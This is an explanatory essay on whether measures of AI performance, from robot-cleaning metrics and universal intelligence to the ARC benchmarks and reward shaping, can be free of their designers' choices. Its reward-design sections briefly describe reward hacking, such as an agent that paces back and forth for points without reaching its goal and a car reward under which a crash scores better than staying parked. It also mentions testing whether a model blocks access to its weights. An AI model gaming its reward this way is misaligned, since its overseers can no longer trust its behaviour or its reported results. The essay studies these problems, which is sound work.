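Suppose a house has 100 squares and three occasions a day, and either of two robots could clean it. The first is a low vacuum cleaner that patrols constantly and keeps 95 squares clean on average, but it steers around toys and can't reach the dirty cups on the table, so no room is ever ready. The second is slower but has an arm. It puts things away, washes the cups and vacuums each room shortly before somebody needs it. All three occasions go well, but on average only 60 squares are clean.

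| | Floor score *F* | Readiness score *P* |
|---|---|---|
| Patrolling vacuum cleaner | 0.95 | 0 |
| Robot with an arm | 0.60 | 1 |

Neither formula mentions wheels, arms or software, so both measures are independent in content as far as their wording goes. Yet a machine scores better on *F* if it covers ground, and better on *P* if it recognises objects and has the family's timetable. An engineer who already had a vacuum cleaner in mind would find squares a natural choice, because such a machine cleans squares. The cups don't lower *F*, because its ontology doesn't include them.

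The engineers could combine the scores as *wF* + (1 − *w*)*P*, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The vacuum cleaner then scores 0.95*w* and the robot with an arm scores 1 − 0.4*w*, so the vacuum cleaner wins if *w* is more than about 0.74. Someone still has to choose *w*. The combined ontology also has gaps. If a child has left a half-built tower of blocks in the living room, the readiness score counts it as something to clear away before visitors come, but the child thinks it belongs there.

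### What the machine is supposed to be good at

Engineers also bring ideas about intelligence itself into a specification. For example, once Clancey came to see an expert system as building a model of some part of the world, he argued that evaluators of medical programs should look beyond the name of the disease and check whether the diagnosis accounts for the symptoms that need explaining. Two programs that name the same disease could then get different marks. The patients and their illnesses are the same under either test, but the evaluator has a new theory of what the program is doing.

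A more widespread assumption is that intelligence is skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls this the *instrumentality thesis* and finds it in many accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Someone who accepts the thesis treats the choice of goal as separate from the machine's intelligence. A robot that dismantles the child's tower quickly and without losing a block would score well on clearing the living room. If intelligence also includes working out which goals are worth pursuing, a better robot might leave the tower alone or question the instruction.

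Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that the choice between subservient machines and machines that help people decide on goals is a question of values, which the usual definition settles without discussion. They don't claim that everyone should want machines that dissent. Russell proposes a robot that is uncertain about its objective and so defers to people. Such a robot might ask before it touched the tower, but it would be trying to find out what the family wants, not whether the family is right to want it.

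Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain the disagreement by calling intelligence a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it, so people with different values will draw up different tests. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested testing whether a machine could walk into an average American home and make coffee. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework, leaves out physical tasks, so a robot that learned to tidy a house would have made no progress towards AGI by its measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that the framework doesn't explain this omission, and they make a similar complaint about the AI researcher François Chollet, whose measure of intelligence takes a range of human tasks for granted.

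They also notice that most benchmarks test a single system alone. Researchers in *human-centred computing*, who study people and machines as parts of one working system, had made a related complaint about software for offices and control rooms. Hoffman, Hancock and Bradshaw (2010), in *Metrics, Metrics, Metrics, Part 2*, objected that American government funding programmes kept asking for measures of efficiency, effort and accuracy. They wanted evaluators to measure the whole system's work, including its effects on workplace culture and the health of the community.

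Suppose one person in a family used to vacuum the floor in 30 minutes. A robot now does it in 20, but first four people must each spend 10 minutes picking up their things. The robot is faster, but the family now does 40 minutes of work instead of 30. A test that starts once the floor is clear would not count the family's work.

Hoffman and colleagues also point out that a measurement doesn't determine what counts as good enough. A score of 85% correct might be useful in one setting and dangerous in another, so somebody has to set a policy separately from the measurement. They propose comparing the best and worst performers using a new tool with the best and worst using the old method. An average might hide, for instance, that the best improved while the worst deteriorated, which may mean the organisation needs better training. But this comparison still scores people on the main task, so it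 would miss most of the wider effects that Hoffman and colleagues wanted evaluators to measure.

### When a point of view does harm

None of this shows that engineers' measures are wrong, because every description has some ontology. A road map and a geological map of the same valley show different things, and both can be accurate. The square-root rule assumes that there are numbers, but that is no reason for calculator makers to reject it. Once the family has agreed on what a clean square is, it is a fact that 95 squares are clean, and an engineer's rival could get the same count. Domain experts such as physicians and housekeepers have ontologies too, so Clancey's argument alone is no reason to have them supply the measure instead of engineers.

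A recent version of the dispute concerns measuring how far an AI system is pursuing a given goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a proposal under which a mouse in a maze is directed towards cheese to the extent that one can predict its moves by assuming it chooses the best way to get cheese. They replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will end up in wherever it goes. Random wandering and single-minded pursuit then look identical, and whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the researcher models its choices. Even with cheese, it is hard to say whether the goal is this piece, any piece or relief from hunger. They conclude that such a measure shows how well a model fits a system, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

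Their objection applies to tests of what a machine is aiming at, such as whether a language model is trying to block people's access to its weights. It is much weaker against *F* or *P*, because people can inspect a floor without knowing what the robot is aiming at. Scoring results removes one way in which a measure depends on the observer, but someone still has to choose which results to count.

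A designer's ontology does harm when it changes which machine scores best in a way that the people who need the machine would reject. Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius changes the numbers but not which of two rooms is warmer. *F* and *P*, however, rank the two robots in opposite orders. If the family tried both robots and preferred the one with the arm, *F* would have misled them. If they cared only about dust, because one of them has asthma, *F* would be the better measure, and leaving out cups would do no harm.

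By this standard, whether a measure is harmless depends on which machines exist. When every robot on the market was a vacuum cleaner, none could clear a table, so all would have scored about zero on readiness, and *F* would have been a sensible way to choose among them. The same *F* becomes misleading once someone builds a robot with an arm. An authority can't rule this out in advance unless it can foresee the designs.

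Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard value-laden choices as a flaw, and ask mainly that people make them openly. Openness helps. For example, Dyson could challenge the receptacle clause in court because the Commission had published it. But manufacturers had to label their machines under that clause for years before the court annulled it, and an assumption such as "a house is a set of squares" is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

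One way to look for such assumptions is to ask several people to write a measure for the same requirement, score the same machines on each measure, and investigate wherever the rankings differ. The people writing the measures would need to think differently from one another, since two vacuum-cleaner engineers might both start with squares. Engineers may struggle to supply that variety themselves. Agre recalls that as a graduate student he read philosophy and psychology as if every text described a mechanism, and that his colleagues in AI could barely make sense of the suggestion that people don't run their lives by plans.

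## Can a mathematical definition of intelligence avoid the designer's choices?

An engineer's score for a robot leaves out the cups if it counts clean squares, or much of the dust if it counts rooms ready for breakfast. Scoring a machine on every task that a computer could set it would be one way to leave nothing out. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from an informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into mathematics phrase by phrase. If they succeeded, an authority could use a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion about which tasks matter.

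### Universal intelligence, term by term

The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = the sum of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*) over all environments *μ* in *E*.

The agent *π* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on everything the agent has seen so far. A program or a person pressing keys can follow such a rule.

An environment *μ* receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, two coins are tossed each round and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, "one head" is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Nobody has to tell the agent its goal, because the goal in any environment is whatever earns reward there.

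*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so Legg and Hutter had to compare early rewards with late ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but the second overtakes it after round 640. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. Someone would then have to choose the rate, but Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without a free parameter. They instead admit only environments whose rewards total at most 1, however long they run.

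*E* contains every environment that respects this limit and is computable, meaning that a program could calculate its probabilities. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. An environment's weight depends on its *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K*(*μ*), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen *reference machine*. The reference machine must be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

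Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial gives the same four numbers and then 58. Legg and Hutter give simple environments the most weight so that agents do well on average if they expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

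### Why it looks free of any designer

Legg and Hutter point out that the designers of an ordinary intelligence test choose the problems and decide how much each is worth, and that their culture, values and theories affect both choices. Universal intelligence, the measure Legg and Hutter propose, has no list of problems. It is based on computation, and every general model of computation proposed so far has the same power, so it is hard to see computation as the product of one culture. They write that the measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

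The definition also ignores how the agent works. A huge table of stored answers would score the same as a program that computed them, as with the two square-root calculators. IBM's Deep Blue would score very low because it plays chess superbly but can do nothing else. A crude program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation would score higher.

The measure therefore seems independent of an AI's design in time, content and authorship. However, no program can compute *K* exactly, so people have to estimate the scores.

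### The choice of reference machine

Anyone who wants to estimate universal intelligence has to choose a specific reference machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) bases its machine on BF, a programming language with only eight commands. Another equally universal language would have given short programs to different environments.

Suppose there are only two environments, a floor made of squares and a household with a timetable. Agent A scores 0.9 on the floor and 0.1 in the household, and agent B does the reverse. In a language with a built-in command for grids, the floor might need 2 bits and the household 5. Then

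A scores 2⁻² × 0.9 + 2⁻⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.228, and

B scores 2⁻² × 0.1 + 2⁻⁵ × 0.9 ≈ 0.053.

In a language with a built-in command for timetables, the lengths might be the other way round.

| Bits for the floor | Bits for the household | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.053 | 0.228 |

A scores higher than B whenever the floor has the shorter program, even by one bit. The two engineers who scored robots on clean squares and on ready rooms had to choose a weight *w* to combine their measures. Here the program lengths determine the weight, which is 8/9 for the floor in the first row. But the lengths depend on the programming language, which somebody chose.

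The *invariance theorem* limits how much this choice can change *K*. Any universal machine can run another's programs once it has a translator, so a change of machine alters *K* by no more than the translator's length. Mathematicians often treat the choice as harmless for this reason, and a few bits hardly matter for long programs. But *K* is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so adding a constant to it multiplies the weight. Between the first and last rows of the table, each length changes by three bits, which makes one weight eight times smaller and the other eight times larger.

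Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, a few paragraphs before they call their measure objective. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if people choose among simple reference machines.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

Eight years later, Hutter returned to the question with Jan Leike, studying AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers all computable environments that fit its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it because it isn't computable. If AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine, no agent has higher universal intelligence than AIXI.

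Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can do almost as badly as possible if the machine used to define it differs from the one used to measure it. The theory requires only that every environment has some positive weight. If AIXI's first action is to move left, one can define an environment that always gives zero reward to agents that start by moving left and full reward to all others. If the measure gives this environment 99% of the weight and divides the remaining 1% among all environments as before, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that always moves right scores at least 0.99.

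One can also keep the measure fixed and change the agent's prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that puts almost all the weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They call these weights a *dogmatic prior*. An AIXI with this prior follows the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. AIXI is wrong to expect zero reward for departing from the policy, but it would have to depart to find that out. By choosing a bad enough policy, Leike and Hutter can bring AIXI's score on an ordinary measure as close to the minimum as they like. They also prove that every computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence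 is "entirely subjective", so Hutter has co-authored both verdicts.

A bad reference machine does less damage to a program that only predicts than to an agent that acts. A predictor sees what happens next regardless of its guess, so the evidence corrects it after a limited number of mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it took, and AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct a bad start.

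Without weights on the environments, the definition can't rank AIXI above an agent that does nothing. One agent could then be said to beat another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent that no other agent beats is called *Pareto optimal*. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every other agent is too. Whenever two agents behave differently, someone can write an environment that reproduces their shared history up to the point where they diverge, and then rewards one forever and the other never.

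### Can anyone find a neutral machine?

The rigged machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would exclude them. Markus Müller tried to derive one by letting universal machines simulate one another, with short translators more likely than long ones. He looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. Requiring short translators to and from a standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard. A short translator in one direction isn't enough to exclude the rigged machines. Leike and Hutter calculate that a dogmatic machine whose AIXI disobeys only when it expects less than 1% of the maximum reward needs at most seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

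Two simple reference machines might still rank highly intelligent agents in much the same way. But given the theorems, anyone who relies on this must first explain what makes a machine simple, without assuming a machine on which to measure simplicity.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) compares the search for a good reference machine to asking what makes a programming language desirable apart from taste, and suggests symmetry as one condition. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) had worked out such a condition for environments that can punish as well as reward. If one agent treats punishments exactly as another treats rewards, their scores should be equal and opposite. This condition excludes some lopsided reference machines but doesn't determine whether floors or households have the shorter programs.

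The 2021 paper also suggests that dependence on the machine "could be considered a feature", because there may be many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, one could choose a machine on which chess environments are easiest to program. This seems the best reply because it makes the formula useful, but only to people who already know what they want to measure.

Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the designer's choice either, because the designer must then choose how to weight the machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies such averages for the related problem of predicting sequences. It proves that the averages giving every universal machine a positive weight produce exactly the same set of predictors as one could get by choosing a single universal machine.

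Even if people agreed on a machine, the resulting measure might not suit a practical buyer. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. If describing a realistic household took 1,000 bits, two robots that differed only in how well they ran the household would have the same universal intelligence to about 300 decimal places.

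### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell had already taken a different approach in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997). He argued that engineers get little help from a standard that no real machine can meet. A chess program that examined every possible continuation would choose perfect moves, but the opponent would be dead before it made one. Russell proposed that engineers aim for *bounded optimality*, which means finding the best program for the machine they have. If *M* is the machine, *E* the environments it will face and *U* the performance measure, the bounded-optimal program is

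the program *l*, among all those that *M* can run, with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*, *U*),

where *V* is the expected score when *M* runs *l* in *E*, including the cost of any delay.

Russell and Devika Subramanian illustrated the idea in 1995 with a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a letter arrives every second and the machine must read its postcode before the next letter arrives. An accurate program reads 99% of postcodes correctly but takes 1.5 seconds for each, so it misses every deadline. A faster program that reads 90% correctly in 0.5 seconds is therefore better. On a computer twice as fast, the accurate program takes 0.75 seconds and is the better program.

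Russell deliberately gives up independence in content. *U* can still be a count of correctly sorted letters that makes no reference to the computer, but whether a program is as good as it should be now depends on *M*. Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on hard enough problems and with a computer faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original computer. Small differences in hardware then no longer matter. But as with the invariance theorem, the constant may be large, so a letter sorter that runs ten times too slowly could still meet the standard.

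Legg and Hutter consider limits on computing resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They seem right about the word "intelligent". But Russell's definition is more useful to an engineer who has one computer and a stream of letters and needs to know which program to install.

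### Subtracting what the developer supplied

François Chollet raised another objection to measuring skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in their own knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A chess program with the best move stored for every position would play perfectly without having learned anything.

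Built-in knowledge is very useful, of course. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with a good deal of knowledge about it, and that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. A passenger has no reason to care where the car's skill came from. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he had to discount what it started with. In outline, his measure of intelligence is an average over tasks of

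skill × difficulty of generalisation / (priors + experience).

*Priors* are what the system knows about a task before it practises, and *experience* is the information it gets from practice. The difficulty of generalisation reflects how far the test goes beyond what the system practised.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task of difficulty 1, and begin with 10 units of relevant knowledge each. The first needs 90 units of experience and scores 0.9/100 = 0.009. The second needs 10 and scores 0.9/20 = 0.045, five times as much. If it then turns out that the second system's developer had built in another 80 units of knowledge, its score falls to 0.9/100, the same as the first system's, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

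Chollet's measure isn't independent in content, because two taxis that drive identically can get different scores. The full version measures information by the length of the shortest description in a fixed universal language, so it also depends on a reference machine. Someone must also choose the range of tasks.

It also matters who decides which priors are fair. Chollet wanted to compare machines with people, so he allowed the knowledge that, according to some developmental psychologists, people have from birth or soon after. This *core knowledge* includes knowing that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as counting and comparing small numbers and elementary geometry. It excludes language. The list is reasonable for that comparison, but psychologists disagree about how much infants know, and a different purpose might call for a different list. For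 example, someone who wanted a machine to explore the ocean floor would have little reason to limit its priors to what infants know.

### The ARC tests

Chollet's 2019 paper included a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to equalise priors by using only core knowledge, and to limit experience by making every task new and keeping some secret.

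Developers can read the list of priors too. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver with no neural network, in which pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide a search for short programs. It scored 13.33% on public tasks from ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, using 30 seconds of processor time per task. Building in core knowledge is fair by Chollet's rules, since people are assumed to have it too. Still, the designers relied on his choice of priors to decide what to build in.

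Scores on the ARC tests stayed low for some time and then rose quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 annual competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% on hidden tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts an agent into turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal, and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers an analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, two leading models of the time, which both scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, using fewer actions than the median human tester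 on 96% of the levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100%.

Those near-perfect scores came from one of two set-ups, a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that these two features tripled an earlier model's score. In the other set-up, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, connects every model to the games through a standard *harness*, software that lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

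The set-up changes the gaps between competitors. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With provider adapters, Astra's lead over Gemini shrinks from 20.5 points to 2.5. ARC Prize has to decide whether the agent is the model alone or the model with its memory, and neither answer is wrong. The European Commission faced a similar decision when it specified the state of a vacuum cleaner's dust receptacle.

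The competition's rules also supply something like Russell's *M*. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had to run without internet access, with twelve hours on four graphics processors for ARC-AGI-2. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters into these limits, the developers removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. The entry scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. ARC Prize also agrees with Russell about resources more generally. Its *Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost of each task, on the principle that intelligence includes solving problems with minimal resources.

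The ARC-AGI-3 score covers only part of Chollet's denominator. It counts the actions an agent takes in a game, but not the text, code and other games that developers used to train the model. The test instead relies on its games being new to the model. This protection weakens over time, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that even carefully built static tests can become vulnerable as developers aim their training data at them. A high score may then partly reflect experience that the test was supposed to exclude. It is still strong evidence of skill, and the small number of actions GPT-6 Astra needs in unfamiliar games is good evidence that it learns their rules quickly.

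ARC Prize has responded to AI progress by writing new tests. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. *ARC Prize 2025* says every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The second half rules out independence in time, because nobody can tell what is hard for AI without trying the tasks on existing systems or at least knowing how those systems work.

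### What a formula can settle

Because Legg and Hutter wrote the reference machine into their formula, Leike and Hutter could change it and calculate the consequences, which made the case against the measure much easier to prove. Anyone who uses the phrase "a wide range of environments" also has to decide which environments count and how much, but nobody could have proved a comparable theorem about that phrase. Like the reference machine, Russell's *M* and Chollet's priors are open to inspection.

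A formula can also show when a choice doesn't matter. If agent A had scored higher than B on both the floor and the household, it would have won on every reference machine, and the family could have bought it without choosing one. Since each agent is better at one of them, the family has to decide how much a clean floor is worth compared with a room ready for breakfast, which theorems about universal machines can't determine.

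## Can a reward function be written without knowing which agent will learn from it?

Once a family has decided how much a clean floor is worth compared with a room ready for breakfast, it has a task metric for its robot. Engineers may then train the robot by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. They could use the family's metric as the reward, in which case the family would have written both the metric and the reward. But many programs learn slowly or not at all from the metric alone, so engineers usually write a separate reward. The best reward depends partly on the program that will learn from it.

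### Why engineers replace the metric

Many task metrics are *sparse*, meaning nearly everything the agent does scores zero. A robot might get 1 point if it opens a door and 0 otherwise. If opening the door takes ten correct moves in a row, and the robot starts by choosing at random among four moves each time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until its first success, it scores 0 whether it reaches for the handle or drives into the wall, so it can't learn from the score that reaching is better. Engineers therefore write a *dense* reward that also gives points for progress, such as touching the handle. Researchers call this *reward shaping*.

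Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning gives much the same advice as Russell and Norvig, that the reward should tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that Sutton and Barto themselves add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of their agents. Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the previous year. Fifteen had shaped their reward, and 22 had refined theirs by trial and error, changing it after seeing what the agent learned.

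Shaping can change the task by accident. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the example of a robot that should reach a goal square as fast as possible. If the robot loses 1 point per step, the fastest route earns the highest total. If it instead earns 1 point for each step towards the goal and nothing for other steps, it can keep earning points by walking back and forth without ever arriving.

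Knox also reports that seven of nine published reward functions for self-driving cars gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. For instance, a car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 for crashing ends up with 3, while the parked car has 0.

### Two points soon or ten points later

A reward function alone doesn't determine what a learner should do. The *discount factor*, *γ*, sets how much the learner values later rewards. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ. If a robot can collect either 2 points one step away or 10 points ten steps away, it should choose the 10 points when *γ* is 0.9 and the 2 points when *γ* is 0.5.

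| Discount factor | 2 points, one step away | 10 points, ten steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 3.49 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.07 |

The robot should walk to the far reward if its discount factor is 0.9 and take the near one if it is 0.8. The best behaviour changes at about 0.84, even though the rewards stay the same.

The person who writes the rewards could also specify the discount. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) covers the case where a designer has the preferences and a separate agent does the learning, and it allows the designer to supply rewards and discounts separately. In practice, engineers often choose the discount to suit the algorithm. Knox distinguishes the discount that belongs to the task from the one that engineers set to keep learning stable, which is usually 0.99 or less. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, a discount of 0.99 cuts a reward 23 seconds away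 to a tenth of its value, and a reward a minute away to about 0.2%. If an outside authority wrote the rewards but left the discount to the engineers, the engineers would be choosing part of the goal.

The discount also appears in the best-known method of safe shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer gives each situation *s* a value Φ(*s*) and pays the agent an extra

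*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

for moving from *s* to *s*′. Suppose *γ* is 1 and Φ goes up by 1 with each square nearer the goal. A step forward then earns 1 point and a step back loses 1, so the robot gains nothing by walking back and forth. Under the method's assumptions, which Knox says people often overlook, the extra payments leave the best behaviour unchanged. But whoever writes them has to know *γ*.

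### Hungry and thirsty

Booth and colleagues used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty to test how much the choice of reward depends on the learner. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers tried nine values for each number and discarded the combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 reward functions.

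They trained ten agents on each reward with the Q-learning algorithm and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the task metric. Then they changed the discount or the learning rate (how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates) and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between discounts of 0.99 and 0.8, and no more than 0.12 for any other change of discount or learning rate. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth. Knowing which rewards worked best for one learner was therefore almost no help in choosing a reward for another.

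One reward function took away 1 point in every situation except being neither hungry nor thirsty, which earned 0.1. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 avoided hunger on about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps, compared with about 13,000 for agents with a discount factor of 0.99. These averages come from 1,000 repeat runs. The researchers chose the most extreme cases to repeat, and chance had exaggerated some of them. With one reward function, the algorithms DDQN and A2C at first scored 232,055 and 107. Their averages over 30 more runs were about 139,000 and 15,000, still far apart.

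The study's appendix also gives some support for writing a reward without knowing the learner, since a rescaled version of the task metric suited several learners, though not all. This reward took away 0.05 points whenever the agent was hungry and gave 0.5 whenever it wasn't, regardless of thirst. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, it ranks behaviours exactly as the metric does. In the repeat runs it averaged about 98,000, 107,000 and 101,000 at discounts of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and the rewards that had looked best at 0.8 and 0.5 did no better. But when the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25, the rescaled metric's average fell to about 54,000, while a reward that gave much more for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and not thirsty reached 77,000.

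### Thirty people write a reward

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could in Hungry Thirsty. Each participant knew the task metric and chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward. All the available algorithms could learn from the metric itself, but 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway.

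The researchers found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfit their rewards, meaning they had fitted them too closely to the learner they were using. All 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts. The researchers retested each participant's rewards on standard versions of three algorithms and counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded reward beat the submitted one by a wide margin on at least one algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

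This is a strict test, because someone who only wanted to get the most out of one algorithm might reasonably submit a reward that failed on the other two. The result is good evidence that people's rewards often don't carry over to other algorithms, but it doesn't show that the participants chose bad rewards for their own.

A worse problem was that 53% of the 30 participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. The researchers computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward and compared it with the best behaviour under the metric, so these failures weren't due to a weak learner. Most of the rewards were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were still valid when the corners were opposite.

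The main cause was that people graded each situation on its own without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best behaviour under these sensible-looking rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent can eat for ten steps before it becomes thirsty. The 28-step round trip earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 points, while staying at the water for the same time earns 8.4.

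Physicians or housekeepers asked to grade situations one at a time could easily make the same mistake. To avoid it, they would need to know that the learner adds up its rewards. That is a fact about the design, but an engineer could explain it in a few minutes. Booth and colleagues studied only one simple task, so the percentages may not hold for other tasks. They advise defining the reward twice, once to state the true problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn.

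### The best reward for a limited agent

The idea of two rewards goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, who separated the reward an agent learns from and the *fitness* by which its designer judges it. Researchers call the task of choosing the reward the *optimal reward problem*. If *F* is the designer's score and *A*(*R*) is the agent that results when learner *A* trains on reward *R*, the optimal reward is

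the reward *R*, among those available, with the highest expected *F*(*A*(*R*)).

If the learner always found the best possible behaviour, no reward would serve the designer better than *F* itself. But real learners have limited memory, time and foresight. Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* starts from the finding that the designer of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. When Singh and colleagues searched through rewards for a version of Hungry Thirsty, the best one they found penalised the agent less when it was only hungry than when it was also thirsty. This encouraged the agent to drink, although the designer's score counted only hunger.

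Suppose a robot gets 1 point for reaching a charger ten squares away but can plan only three steps ahead. Every plan it considers scores zero, so it has no reason to move towards the charger. Its designer could add 0.1 points for each square it moves closer and subtract 0.1 for each square it moves away. The robot would then walk to the charger, unless it met a wall that took more than three steps to get round. A robot that could plan twenty steps ahead would reach the charger without the extra points, so the rewards a designer needs to specify for the same goal depend on how far ahead the robot can plan.

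The same dependence appears in language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning extremely slow. To avoid this, the reward model must also give sufficiently different scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce.

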